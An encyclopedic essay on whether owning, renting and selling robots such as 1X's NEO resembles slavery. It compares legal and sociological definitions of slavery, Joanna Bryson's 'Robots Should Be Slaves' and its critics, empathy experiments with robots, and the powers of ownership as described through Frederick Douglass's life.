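# Robots as slaves: the ownership and sale of robots, and why the comparison is disputed

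## What slavery is, what owning a robot means, and how the two were joined

A robot is an artificial system that senses and acts in the world, and almost every robot in use belongs to somebody. Households can now order NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, for $20,000 outright or $499 a month, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. It folds laundry, unloads the dishwasher and waters plants. Some writers compare owning a robot to owning a slave. A few recommend the comparison, but more mean it as a warning. Others say that calling a machine a "slave" is false, harmful to people, or both.

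Customers can only pre-order NEO. 1X (2026) announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production and that the first customers would receive their robots in 2026. It said the first year's capacity of over 10,000 robots had sold out within five days of the launch in October 2025. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the robots to reach American homes towards the end of the year. Tesla is further behind with its rival robot, Optimus. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported in October that customers will wait another year.

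NEO also does less by itself than buyers might expect from its price. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners' robots will manage basic chores, and for anything else owners will book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. When *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a human operator controlled every task. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still thought in July that the hardware needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. For now, a human employee does part of NEO's household work.

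### Three claims in one sentence

People on every side of this argument say "robots are slaves", and they mean at least three things by it.

Some people who call robots slaves mean the robots now on sale, as in "The NEO in my neighbour's kitchen is a slave." Whoever says this has to show that NEO is the kind of thing anyone could enslave.

Others make a conditional claim about future robots. They say that if somebody builds a robot that can suffer, or that cares what happens to it, whoever owns that robot will own a slave. No fact about NEO could refute this claim, and it might be true even if nobody ever builds such a robot. A person can accept it and still treat NEO as a household appliance.

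The remaining claim is about vocabulary: "Nobody can wrong a NEO, and 'slave' is a good word for it because the word reminds its owner of that." Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, made a proposal of this kind in her 2010 chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*. Anyone who makes this claim assumes that the robot has no moral standing, and so has to deny that it is a slave in the sense that millions of human beings were. They therefore disagree with the person who worries about the neighbour's kitchen, although both may use the same words.

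### What an owner has

Lawyers and philosophers tend to divide ownership into parts, though it looks like a single relation between a person and a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) defines "property" as a general term for the rules that govern access to valuable things and control over them. Private property lets particular people use and manage particular objects as they please and exclude everyone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two leading views of private property over the last century: "full liberal ownership", in which an owner has the complete set of powers over the thing, and the "bundle theory", in which the powers are separable and different people can hold different ones.

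The powers in this bundle can be divided between different parties, as they are with NEO. A buyer who pays the full $20,000 can use the robot, lend it, sell it, leave it to an heir or scrap it. A subscriber at $499 a month can use an identical machine but presumably may not sell or scrap it, because 1X keeps those powers. Even a buyer cannot have the robot cook at first, because the company blocks cooking on the early robots. Each of these powers also concerns other people. If a household owns its NEO, for example, the neighbours may not take it, and a court will help the household if they do.

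A robot of this sort is a chattel, the legal word for a piece of movable property such as a chair or a car. The same word gives its name to chattel slavery, in which the law treats a human being as movable property that others can buy and sell.

### Two definitions of slavery

International law has defined slavery in terms of ownership since 1926. The United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), which reissues the 1926 treaty with later amendments, defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers that come with a right of ownership. The drafters had human beings in mind and did not indicate what else might count as "a person".

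*Slavery Convention*, Allain's note for the United Nations on the treaty's history, traces the wording into a supplementary convention of 1956 and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. Modern states generally do not recognise property in human beings, so courts had to decide whether a definition based on ownership still applied to anyone, and they decided that it did. In a 2016 judgment against Brazil, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that "status or condition" covers situations of fact as well as of law, so a person can be a slave even if no one has legal title to her.

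That leaves the question of which powers count. In 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of twenty scholars and anti-slavery campaigners, answered it in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*. They put possession first: control over a person of the kind that someone might have over a thing, strong enough to take away much of that person's liberty for a period whose end the person cannot foresee. Once such control exists, further acts amount to slavery:

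- buying, selling or otherwise transferring the person
- using the person, or managing that use
- profiting from the use, for instance by lending the person out
- passing the person on to an heir
- disposing of the person, or mistreating or neglecting them

Acts such as managing people and profiting from them may not be slavery if no one possesses those people. An employer, for example, does both without possessing the workers. A 1930 treaty defines forced labour as work that a person does under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. Forced labour becomes slavery only where the control amounts to possession.

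The sociologist Orlando Patterson, in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), thought it a mistake to start from property when defining slavery. He agreed that slaves were property, but argued that many other people are too, judging by the powers that others have over them. Husbands and wives have enforceable claims on each other's earnings. Until 1975 American sports clubs could buy and sell professional players against their will, and the tax authorities let the clubs treat them as depreciating assets, yet nobody seriously thinks the players were slaves. In many slaveholding societies, custom or law forbade masters to sell a slave whose family had been in the household for more than two generations, even though that person was still a slave.

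Patterson defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". He thinks slavery requires all three parts of this definition.

A master's domination of a slave is total, whereas a club's power over a player is limited to his sport. The master's domination also rests on force, and Patterson reports finding no slaveholding society in which masters could do without the whip. Slavery typically begins as a substitute for death. A captor spares a prisoner of war, or a community spares a criminal, and the master in effect holds that person's life.

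"Natal alienation" is the loss of all recognised ties of birth, whether to parents, ancestors or children. As Patterson says, slaves had partners, children and friends, but those ties were not binding in court or by custom, so a master could break up a couple or sell a child. Patterson uses natal alienation to explain why slavery passed from mother to child when other forms of lifelong bondage mostly did not. A debt-servant's children still had kin who could claim them, whereas a slave had no claims of birth to pass on, and no outsider had standing to contest the master's claim.

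People forget that dishonour was part of slavery. A slave had no reputation of his own and had standing only through his master, while the master gained standing by owning slaves, even in societies where the slaves produced nothing. Patterson sums up this exclusion from kinship, ancestry and honour as "social death", the phrase in his title.

Scholars have disputed both halves of the theory. The ancient historian Lewis (2016), in *Orlando Patterson, property, and ancient slavery*, argues that the notion of property Patterson attacks has little in common with the one jurists use, and that slave ownership in classical Athens and in Babylonia under Persian rule fits the jurists' notion closely. Lewis seems to be right about the marriage example. A wife's claim on her husband's wages is only one of the rights that make up ownership, while a master has nearly all of them over a slave. But the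 1926 wording is "any or all" of the powers, so on a literal reading one would be enough. The 2012 guidelines rule out that reading by requiring possession. Patterson signed them, as did Antony Honoré, the Oxford jurist whose 1961 essay gave lawyers their standard list of the elements of ownership, so the two camps may agree more in practice than their writings suggest.

The historian Vincent Brown, in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, objects to the concept of "social death". He opens with a woman who died aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. Her fellow captives had esteemed her as an orator and a singer, and there was a tumult when the crew drove the other women below decks before they could see her body go into the water. Their mourning is evidence against any reading of Patterson that says the enslaved lived without social bonds. It is weaker evidence against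 his narrower point that the crew and the law behind them recognised none of those bonds.

### Persons and moral patients

The two definitions differ in many ways, but both describe something that happens to persons. "Person" has a legal sense and an ethical one, and something can be a person in one sense but not the other.

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties. A company such as 1X is a person in this sense because it can own a factory, sign a contract and answer for it in court. Patterson calls the common claim that slaves were not persons in law a fiction, because every slaveholding society he knew of held slaves responsible for their offences, and only a person in law can be responsible for an offence. In ethics, a person is a being with the full moral standing of an adult human. Enslaved people were always persons in this sense, regardless of the law.

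The legal sense of slavery cannot explain why slavery is wrong. Shareholders exercise powers of ownership over legal persons when they buy, sell and dissolve companies, and nobody calls it slavery. A company has no liberty to lose and no life that could go badly for it.

The company is not what philosophers call a moral patient, a being that can be wronged and to which others therefore owe something for its own sake. Hitting a parked car with a hammer wrongs the car's owner, but most people think that hitting a dog with one mainly wrongs the dog, though it may wrong the owner as well. Infants are moral patients although they cannot yet have duties to anyone.

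The claim that a future robot would be a slave if it had "moral standing" may be too broad. People own, breed and sell dogs, and while some philosophers object to this, few owners think of themselves as slaveholders. A person could reasonably use the word "slave" for a robot with the standing of an adult human but not for one with the standing of a dog.

### Self-working tools and manufactured workers

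The association between slaves and artificial workers is much older than robots. In the first book of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle counts slaves among the equipment a household needs, as living possessions alongside the lifeless ones. He then imagines tools that could do their jobs on command or see for themselves what needed doing, like the moving statues that legend credited to Daedalus or the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which in Homer roll into the gods' assembly by themselves. If shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre with no hand to guide them, he argues, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

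Aristotle seems to have meant this as an explanation of why households had slaves, since shuttles do not weave by themselves. Later readers have taken it as a promise that machines would make slavery unnecessary. On either reading, the self-working shuttle replaces the slave, and he gives no hint that the shuttle would itself become a slave.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek linked the two much more closely in his play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". It was published in 1920 and staged in Prague the following year. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on an island and ships them to customers worldwide as cheap labour. "Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, particularly the labour peasants owed to their lord. Čapek said his brother Josef, a painter, suggested the word.

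Strictly, *robota* belongs to serfdom, which the 1956 convention lists separately from slavery. A serf must live and work on another person's land and cannot change his status, but he need not be anyone's property. The plot is closer to chattel slavery. The company sells its robots as goods, and in the opening scene its general manager is ready to have a robot named Sulla cut open just to convince a visitor, Helena Glory, that Sulla is not a woman. Glory has come on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to liberate the robots. The robots later free themselves and kill every human being but one.

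Čapek's robots are made of a substance that behaves like living matter, discovered by the inventor Rossum. The factory mixes it in vats, forms it into organs, spins it into nerves and assembles the parts into bodies that Helena cannot tell from human ones. Later storytellers and advertisers gave robots metal bodies, and some of them added racial features too. The word "robot", which first referred to beings of manufactured flesh, now also refers to machines such as NEO, which has a battery pack, electric motors and an Nvidia processor.

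## Bryson's proposal that robots should be slaves

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that "robots should be built, marketed and considered legally as slaves, not companion peers". She counts talking digital assistants as robots, as well as machines with legs or wheels. Her chapter grew out of an Oxford forum on artificial companions, and some other contributors to the same book wanted such companions to be friends or peers to their owners.

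Bryson asks which metaphor is correct for people's relationship with robots. By "correct" she means both accurate, in that the metaphor describes what people are making, and appropriate, in that it guides what they should try to make and how they should sell it. A metaphor can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, calling robots "friends" might sell many of them even if the word described none of them accurately. Bryson thinks "slave" is correct in both senses, but most of the chapter is about what people should make and sell.

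### Servants you own

Bryson acknowledges that slaves are normally people whom somebody owns, but she wants robots to be "servants you own" rather than "people you own". She therefore asserts much less than her title suggests, because the United Nations' definition of slavery and Patterson's both apply only to people.

Bryson writes that the African slave trade tied slavery to racism and endemic cruelty, and that people are cruellest when they can dehumanise those in their power. But she thinks dehumanisation is wrong only when it happens to someone who really is human. Even so, she later withdrew the word "slave".

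The chapter rests on four claims:

1. Servants are good and useful to have, as long as the arrangement dehumanises nobody.
2. Nothing has to be a person to be a servant, so a robot can be one.
3. Owning robots is both natural and morally acceptable.
4. Nobody should encourage owners to believe that a robot is a person, or leave them believing it.

Bryson uses history to show how useful servants were. In a set of British villages that a historian surveyed for the years 1574 to 1821, about 30 per cent of households had servants. Cooking and cleaning for even a moderately sized family could take two people twelve hours a day. She says the problem with human servants is that they have their own goals and interests and deserve to be able to pursue them, whereas a robot would do the work without anyone having to spend their life on it.

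Bryson's argument depends most on the claim that a servant need not be a person. If the claim is false, owning a robot servant is slavery in the ordinary sense. Bryson points to machines that already do servants' work, such as washing machines and lawnmowers, which nobody takes for persons. These are good evidence for the claim about chores like laundry, but she also expected early household robots to mind and tutor children, and there she is extrapolating from simpler machines. She observes that none of these jobs requires a human shape, but she does not discuss what sort of mind they might require.

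### From ownership to a duty on builders

Bryson begins from the fact that robots exist only because people decide to make them. The makers also determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying how it will acquire its intelligence. She concludes that people own robots and are entirely responsible for them. This is hard to dispute as a description of present law, but the argument needs more to justify ownership, because parents also decide to have children and do not own them. For Bryson, the difference is that a builder chooses what the robot will want and whether it can mind anything.

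She then argues that people who treat robots as persons waste time and money and misplace blame. She is answering the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1987 for granting the rights of agency to anything whose behaviour people can best explain by treating it as intentional. He thought wrongly trivialising a sentient being would be so bad that it is safer to err on the side of caution. Bryson sympathises, but replies that this caution also does harm.

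People have limited time and attention for social relationships, and whatever they give a robot they cannot give to friends or family. Bryson would ask what a person spends on an artificial companion, what they give up for it, and whether the benefits outweigh the losses to everyone affected. She admits that the benefits can be greater, since isolated elderly people, for instance, are healthier with a dog, and a robot might do them similar good. Her argument is against waste, so it does not rule out every robot companion.

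Bryson was surprised by how readily people made the mistake. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it.

Bryson's argument about blame starts with military robots. Some researchers had suggested that robots might make more ethical decisions than humans in some battlefield situations, and she objects to saying that the machine decides anything. When a tool does damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was defective. She compares blaming a robot to blaming only the privates for the abuse at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, even though the chain of command had created the conditions they worked in.

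In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) extends the point to robots that learn. If a dog or a car kills a child, the owner is not charged with murder but may be held responsible for negligence or manslaughter, and she sees no reason to treat a robot's owner differently. She also argues that designers are not excused when a complex system does something they did not foresee.

Bryson concludes that builders must not make robots to which their owners would have moral obligations. As she writes in the 2016 paper, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." Owners who had such obligations would have acquired a dependant when they wanted a servant, and owners who wrongly believed they had them would waste resources on the robot.

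One gap in Bryson's argument comes from how she used "moral agency" in 2010. She meant the status of something to which people owe obligations, which is closer to being a moral patient. A moral agent is usually something that can deserve blame. Her case about military robots supports the view that people should not treat robots as agents, but it does not show that people cannot wrong a robot. By 2016 she was using separate words for the two statuses.

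### The unstaffed railway station

Bryson's best illustration of lost responsibility is an unstaffed railway station, which involves no advanced AI. The station ordinarily works well, and its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk in a small rural station could. Then, at six on a Sunday morning, a train fails to make its scheduled stop. A passenger on the platform has a flight to catch, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport.

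A passenger can expect a clerk on duty to do whatever a reasonable person could do at that hour. If a machine replaces the clerk, the passenger can expect only what the machine can do, which depends largely on how much the company chose to pay for it. Replacing the clerk therefore saves the company wages and also lowers the standard of service it has to meet, without anyone having to decide to abandon the passenger.

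The ticket machine example does not quite fit Bryson's warning about being too generous with personhood, because no passenger mistakes a ticket machine for a person. The responsibility disappeared along with the clerk, and a railway that called its machines slaves could leave a passenger in the same position. The example does support her wider point that automation lets institutions shed duties unless somebody assigns them to a human.

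Bryson co-wrote the five Principles of Robotics that the United Kingdom's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted in 2011, and she reprints them in the 2016 paper. Under the fifth, it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, just as it is for a car.

Robots such as NEO make it harder to see who is responsible for what a robot does, because they sometimes work by themselves and are sometimes steered by a 1X employee. Bryson sets aside remotely steered robots because they are already slaves "in such an extreme sense" that nobody would credit them with moral agency, since they do exactly what their operators decide. If a NEO breaks a vase while an employee is steering it, the owner knows that a person broke it. If the robot was working by itself, the owner has to ask who set its limits and who chose to let it near the vase.

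### How to build a robot that nobody owes anything

Bryson proposes several design measures, each guarding against a different way an owner might come to have obligations to a robot, or to believe they do.

| Measure | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| No human shape, if the builder can help it | Owners reasoning about the robot as if it were a human being |
| Continuous wireless backup of its memories to another site | A "death" when the body breaks or the house burns down |
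| Mass-produced, interchangeable bodies | Any hesitation over whether to save a human or the robot from a fire |
| No programmed suffering | A robot that its owner could wrong by frustrating or mistreating it |
| Access to the program level as well as the social interface | A false picture of the robot that rests only on how it talks and behaves |

A useful robot has to notice when things go wrong, but Bryson thinks it can be built to do so without suffering. Its builder can have it treat a blocked goal as a planning problem. It could also detect that someone is kicking it and stay away from that person until it has notified its owner, and it need not feel pain to do this. This leaves open whether such a robot could still be wronged, a question that also arises for robots built to want their work.

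Giving the robot a plain shape and providing access to its program keep owners from forming false beliefs about it, and the ban on suffering is supposed to ensure that they owe it nothing. Backups and spare bodies make the robot replaceable, and Bryson infers that nobody need then grieve for it or risk a life for it. But a replaceable robot could still be in pain, so the other measures do little good if the ban on suffering fails.

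NEO would do badly on the first measure, since 1X gave it a human form. Bryson allows a human form where a builder cannot avoid it, and a company could argue that a machine that unloads dishwashers in human kitchens needs arms and hands at human height, though it would be harder to argue that the machine needs a head.

### Does she want to deny robots their rights?

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2017 that people confuse the question of whether robots can have rights with the question of whether they should. He reads Bryson as conceding that robots can have rights but wanting society to deny them.

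Gunkel is right about what Bryson concedes. At the end of the 2016 paper, in a passage he quotes, she says that a society can certainly define robots as moral agents and patients. Earlier in the paper, she notes that people already give this kind of standing to particular books and flags. She also allows that engineers might one day build a robot that meets today's requirements for being a moral patient.

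But "deny" suggests that a robot with a claim already exists and is refused. Bryson's advice applies before anyone has built the robot. A couple who decide against having children do not deny a child its rights. Bryson makes a similar point when she writes that her policy cannot make AI worse off unless one believes in rights of the "unbuilt".

Bryson had already complained that Gunkel's 2012 book overlooked her concern for the welfare of AI as well as that of humans. She had argued that builders should not make systems that compete with people for resources, long for higher status, or fear injury, extinction or humiliation. This is a real concern for the interests of machines, but an unusual one, because builders act on it by making machines without those interests.

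Gunkel's reading does fit the case of a careless or defiant builder who breaks the design rule and sells a robot that can suffer. In 2010 Bryson wanted the law to treat robots as slaves, and she made no exception for such a robot. In 2016 she doubted that any coherent ethics would make it right to "afford" moral status to AI, a word that implies society could withhold that status. If a judge applied either statement to the suffering robot, the result would be what Gunkel describes. Bryson wrote her rules for a world in which builders follow them, and she says very little about what anyone owes to a robot built in breach of them.

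### What people feel for robots

Gunkel also makes the practical objection that telling people to regard robots as slaves or tools will not work, because people will respond to robots as social beings whatever they are told. He cites two experiments that, according to him, show that people feel for a robot even when they have dealt with it before and know that it is a machine.

One of them, *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* by Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, fits this summary fairly well. It used Pleo, a robot that resembles a baby dinosaur. Some participants spent ten minutes with the robot beforehand, while others had never seen it. All of them watched a video of the robot being treated in a friendly way and a video of it being tortured. The torture video produced more physiological arousal, more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and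 participants expressed concern for the robot. Spending ten minutes with the robot beforehand had no effect on these reactions.

The other study provides weaker support. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, showed 15 students 56 photographs of human and robot hands while recording electrical activity at the scalp. Half of the pictures showed something painful, such as a knife cutting a finger. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, painful scenes produced a stronger signal than harmless ones for both kinds of hand. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the researchers found this difference only for human hands (p = 0.018, against p = 0.381 for robot hands).

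The early difference looks like slower or weaker empathy for robots, but the direct test of whether the two hands differed fell short of significance (p = 0.079), and with 15 participants the difference could be chance. Suzuki and colleagues do not report that the students had ever met a robot, so their experiment cannot show that empathy lasts once people are familiar with one. Their robot hand also had the same basic shape as the human hand, and they suggest testing a hand without fingers. If people responded less to such a hand, that would support Bryson's advice against human shapes. Following that advice may not be enough, though, since people also empathized with Pleo, a robot dinosaur.

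In a newer experiment, reported in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) first asked 63 adults online for words to describe what various human and robot faces were feeling. For faces with a needle stuck in them, "pain" was the most common answer for both robots (179 uses) and humans (167). People also described the robots as "broken", which was not among the ten most common words for humans. The question assumed that the robots were feeling something, so the answers may be weak evidence of what participants believed.

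Chin and colleagues then measured blood flow in the front of the brain while 39 adults looked at such pictures. They found no significant difference between responses to human pain and to robot pain, although the participants' ratings of the pain did differ. In a sample this small, finding no significant difference is poor evidence that the responses were the same.

When researchers ask people directly, they usually report more empathy for humans than for robots. The students in Suzuki and colleagues' experiment distinguished more sharply between painful and harmless scenes when the hand was human. In *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments*, a 2023 study, participants rated both human and robot avatars as embarrassed in awkward situations, but they rated the humans as more embarrassed.

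Feeling for a robot does not stop people from hurting it, either. Bartneck, Rosalia, Menges and Deckers repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the student who receives electric shocks for mistakes. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, according to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). For *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021), researchers asked people to strike a robot and then told them they did not have to. One participant had been looking forward to it and wanted to be the first to break a robot that was supposed to be hard to break.

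Bryson's earlier writings contain a reply to Gunkel's objection. In 2010 she wrote that some people talk to their plants and others to their doorknobs, which does no harm as long as their neighbours and relatives know that these things do not understand. She did not want to stop anyone naming or petting a robot, but she wanted most people to know that it is a machine and to spend time and money on it accordingly. In 2016 she compared robots to fictional characters and plush toys, which people can care about without forgetting what they are.

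The two of them disagree less about feelings than about decisions. The experiments measure feelings, by recording how people's bodies or brains respond to a picture or a video and what they say about it afterwards. Bryson fears that owners will neglect their relatives for a robot or spend money on it that they cannot spare, but none of the experiments measures whether they do. People can feel strongly about a robot without making such decisions, just as readers can cry over a character in a novel.

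Bryson's comparison of robots to plush toys has a weakness, which she partly admits. Plush toys do not hold conversations, and she expects robot sellers to exploit their customers' intuitions. The principle against deceptive design was the hardest of the Principles of Robotics to phrase, because many therapy and toy robots are supposed to seem alive. "Principles of Robotics" requires only that buyers be able to find documentation, even on the internet, about how the robot's "mind" works. That seems a weak defence when the manufacturer profits from the owner's affection for the robot. Bryson also takes seriously the worry that mistreating a humanlike robot could make people treat each other worse, which is a separate argument about harm to owners.

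### When the builder cannot tell

Bryson thought builders could follow the design rule without knowing which robots can suffer. In 2016, she wrote that people can stay agnostic about whether AI has conscious experience because they can simply decline to build motivations that involve suffering. As proof, she pointed to existing systems, many of which already act on their own initiative and none of which, she said, suffers.

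Few people would dispute this for a chess program. But a builder who is unsure whether a more complex robot suffers cannot rely on Bryson's confidence. The difficulty is greatest for robots that acquire their motivations through learning. Bryson says the principles of optimisation behind machine learning are clear enough to settle who is responsible for the result, and she seems to be right. But a builder who understands the training well enough to be responsible for the robot may still not know whether it can suffer.

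The rule could mean that builders may go ahead unless they have good reason to think the robot is a moral patient or, more strictly, only if they have good reason to think it is not. Bryson's chapter supports the strict reading, though she does not explicitly choose between the two. She says that owners should know their robots do not suffer, and owners can hardly know this if the builder does not.

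If Bryson's rule is read strictly, her position is closer to Dennett's than she suggests. When it is unclear whether a robot can suffer, Dennett would give it the benefit of the doubt once it exists, and Bryson would have the builder not make it. Her policy avoids both wronging a moral patient and wasting care on a tool. But people lose whatever useful work the robot would have done, and the loss grows as suffering becomes harder to rule out. If nobody could rule it out for capable robots, the strict rule would forbid them all, whereas Bryson hoped that the number of robot owners would keep increasing. She does not say how much doubt is too much, though her policy needs such a limit.

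Bryson comes closest to an answer when she considers the theory that useful intelligence might be impossible without pain and social striving. She knew of no evidence for it, but wrote that if someone demonstrated it, people should stop, seek advice, and decide through legislation and social norms how much agency to permit given the benefits. A cautious builder could apply the same advice to a single doubtful design.

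Mass production makes caution more important. Robots built to one design are presumably all moral patients or none of them are, so if 1X misjudged a design, it could repeat the mistake more than 10,000 times in a year. A rule for builders would do little to help people who had already bought those robots. Off-site backups would let these owners restore a destroyed robot if they were unsure of its moral status, but would not undo any pain it had felt.

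## Which features of slavery carry over to a robot that is bought and sold

Bryson addressed her design rule to builders, but owners do most of the things that invite comparison with slavery. They buy robots, rent them, resell them, wipe their memories and throw them away. Following a single NEO through these steps shows which of its owner's powers match a slaveholder's. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, described in his autobiographies what it was like to be subject to several of these powers.

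### From delivery to scrap

A household that buys a NEO outright owns the machine, but probably not its software. Companies that sell connected devices usually license the software, so the buyer may run it but not copy or alter it, and the company can change it later through updates. On those terms, 1X decides what the household's robot can do. For example, no owner can lift the block on cooking. A maker may also keep benefiting from a robot after selling it. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, point out that iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner maps its owner's home with a camera and sensors and continually collects data about it.

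Masters sometimes divided their powers too. Thomas Auld owned Frederick Douglass but sent him to Baltimore for years to live with and serve Auld's brother Hugh. This did not help Douglass, because neither brother gave up any power to him.

A household can also hire a NEO by the month. The household then decides which chores the robot does, and 1X, as the owner, presumably takes it back if the payments stop. Slaveholders routinely hired out the people they owned. Thomas Auld hired Douglass out to Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking the will of slaves, and Covey whipped him nearly every week for six months. Later, when Douglass earned wages as a caulker in the Baltimore shipyards, he had to hand them over to Hugh Auld each week, which he bitterly resented. The rent for a NEO also goes to its owner, but a NEO has no use for money.

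The household may partly be hiring the time of the 1X employee who steers the robot and presumably earns a wage for it. Birhane and van Dijk argue that systems that look autonomous depend throughout on human labour, much of it badly paid, so it is hard to separate the machine that supposedly does the job from that labour.

If the household later sells its NEO, the maker's share of the ownership could matter more than the seller's. The robot would be useless to its new owner if 1X refused to transfer the software licence. For enslaved people, a sale or a death in the master's family could end a marriage or take away a child. When Douglass's first master died, valuers ranked the boy alongside horses and pigs so that the heirs could divide the estate.

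Before selling the robot, a sensible owner would erase what it had stored about the house and the people in it, and 1X could presumably do the same through an update. No slaveholder had this power. Masters gave people new names and kept them from learning to read, as Hugh Auld did when he stopped his wife from teaching Douglass, but they could not erase what someone knew, and Douglass later published what he remembered. Erasing a NEO's memory is no more troubling than wiping a phone. If a robot's memories mattered to it, though, a reset might be closer to killing it than to selling it.

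An owner who is finished with a NEO can take it to a recycling centre, subject only to the rules on electronic waste, but a subscriber has no right to do so. A maker can sometimes end a robot's working life remotely, whoever owns it. In December 2024 the American company Embodied, which was closing, warned families that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Slave law, by contrast, usually set some limit on killing slaves. By the mid-nineteenth century the American slave states had made it a crime to murder a slave, although courts seldom punished masters for it.

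### Eleven features

The table marks a feature as present if it already applies to a NEO. Some features could apply only to a robot that is a moral patient, because they have to happen to someone.

| Feature of slavery | In a home robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Present | Makers and owners sell robots for money |
| Unpaid work | Only if it is a moral patient | A NEO gets no wages, but nobody owes it any |
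| Control of movement | Present | The owner and the maker decide where it goes and when it runs |
| Alteration | Present | Resets and updates go further than any master could |
| Destruction | Present | Its owner may scrap it for any reason |
| Capture | Absent | A factory makes it, and nobody takes it from an earlier life |
| Violence | Only if it is a moral patient | People can damage a NEO but cannot hurt or frighten it |
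| Separation from kin | Only if it is a moral patient | It has no parents, but a future robot might form attachments that a sale would break |
| Dishonour | Only if it is a moral patient | A NEO has no reputation or self-respect to lose |
| Resistance | Absent | A NEO can malfunction, but it does not oppose its owner |
| Manumission | Absent | The law has no free status to which an owner could release it |

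The four features marked as present are powers that owners have over any movable property. A household can also sell a washing machine, move it, replace its parts and scrap it. These powers were terrible when masters had them over people, but they alone do not show that anyone is a slave.

Patterson gives the example of a professional athlete whose club could sell him against his will. The club had a property claim over him, yet he could go home after the match, marry, sue, or give up the sport. A NEO's owner and maker have nearly every power of ownership over it between them, but the robot is not a person. The fact that something can be owned or sold therefore does not settle whether it is a slave.

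Unpaid work is an even less reliable sign of slavery. The Janissaries, slave soldiers of the Ottoman sultans, drew wages and had more influence than many free subjects, while soup kitchen volunteers work for nothing.

Some features of slavery can carry over to a robot only if it is a moral patient, though being one may not be enough for all of them. A robot that could feel pain could suffer violence, as a dog can. But few people think anyone owes a sheepdog wages, and it is hard to see how anyone could dishonour a robot that had no idea of its own standing.

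Manumission, the freeing of a slave, is the most worrying of the features that do not carry over, because it would still be missing even if a robot became a moral patient. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, count emancipation among the things that people cannot do with an object. An owner who told a robot it was free would only be abandoning it, and whoever picked it up could probably claim it. British supporters bought Frederick Douglass's freedom in 1846, after which no American had a legal claim to him, but no payment could free a robot in this way today.

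### If a robot were a person

The argument that some future robot would be a slave is short:

1. Whoever owns a person holds a slave.
2. People own the robots that they manufacture or buy.
3. Therefore, if a robot were a person, its owner would hold a slave.

The conclusion follows as long as "person" is used in its ethical sense throughout. In the legal sense, companies are persons and shareholders own them, so the first premise is false. "Own" also has to mean more than having some property right, or the sports clubs would have been slaveholders. The premise is much more plausible if the owner has nearly all the powers of ownership and uses them to control the person, which is roughly what the 2012 guidelines mean by possession. People who buy robots have such powers, even if they share them with the maker.

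Patterson's definition gives much the same result. A robot person would have no recognised parents and no kin whose claims a court would hear. Masters overrode the family ties of enslaved people, but the robot would have none from the start, so no outsider would have standing to contest its owner's claim. The public would regard it only as somebody's machine. Patterson thought that masters could never do without the whip. A robot's owner might need only an off switch, but would dominate it just as completely.

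The second premise describes current law, which legislators could change. For now, though, opponents of the argument are more likely to say that no robot could ever be a person.

### The wrong kind of thing?

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher, argue that it makes no sense to think of robots as slaves, because robots are not the kind of being that can be a slave. This puts them at odds both with people who want rights for robots and with Bryson, who thought it was not wrong to dehumanise a robot. Birhane and van Dijk think nobody can dehumanise something that was never human. In their view, anyone who calls a robot a slave has already imagined it as human and then enslaved it.

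They draw on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from lived experience, to argue that being human means being a living body that makes sense of the world by acting in it among other people. A park bench means different things to a skateboarder and a homeless person because they have different skills and needs. A tool can become part of this activity, as a cane extends a blind person's body, but the cane does not acquire a world of its own. On this view a robot is also a tool, though a far more complicated one. When it seems to suffer, it is like the actor in Milgram's experiments who pretended to receive electric shocks. Some participants were badly shaken by what they thought they had done, but they had not wronged the actor.

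This is convincing about NEO. It has a body, but nothing in its design suggests that it matters to the robot whether that body keeps working.

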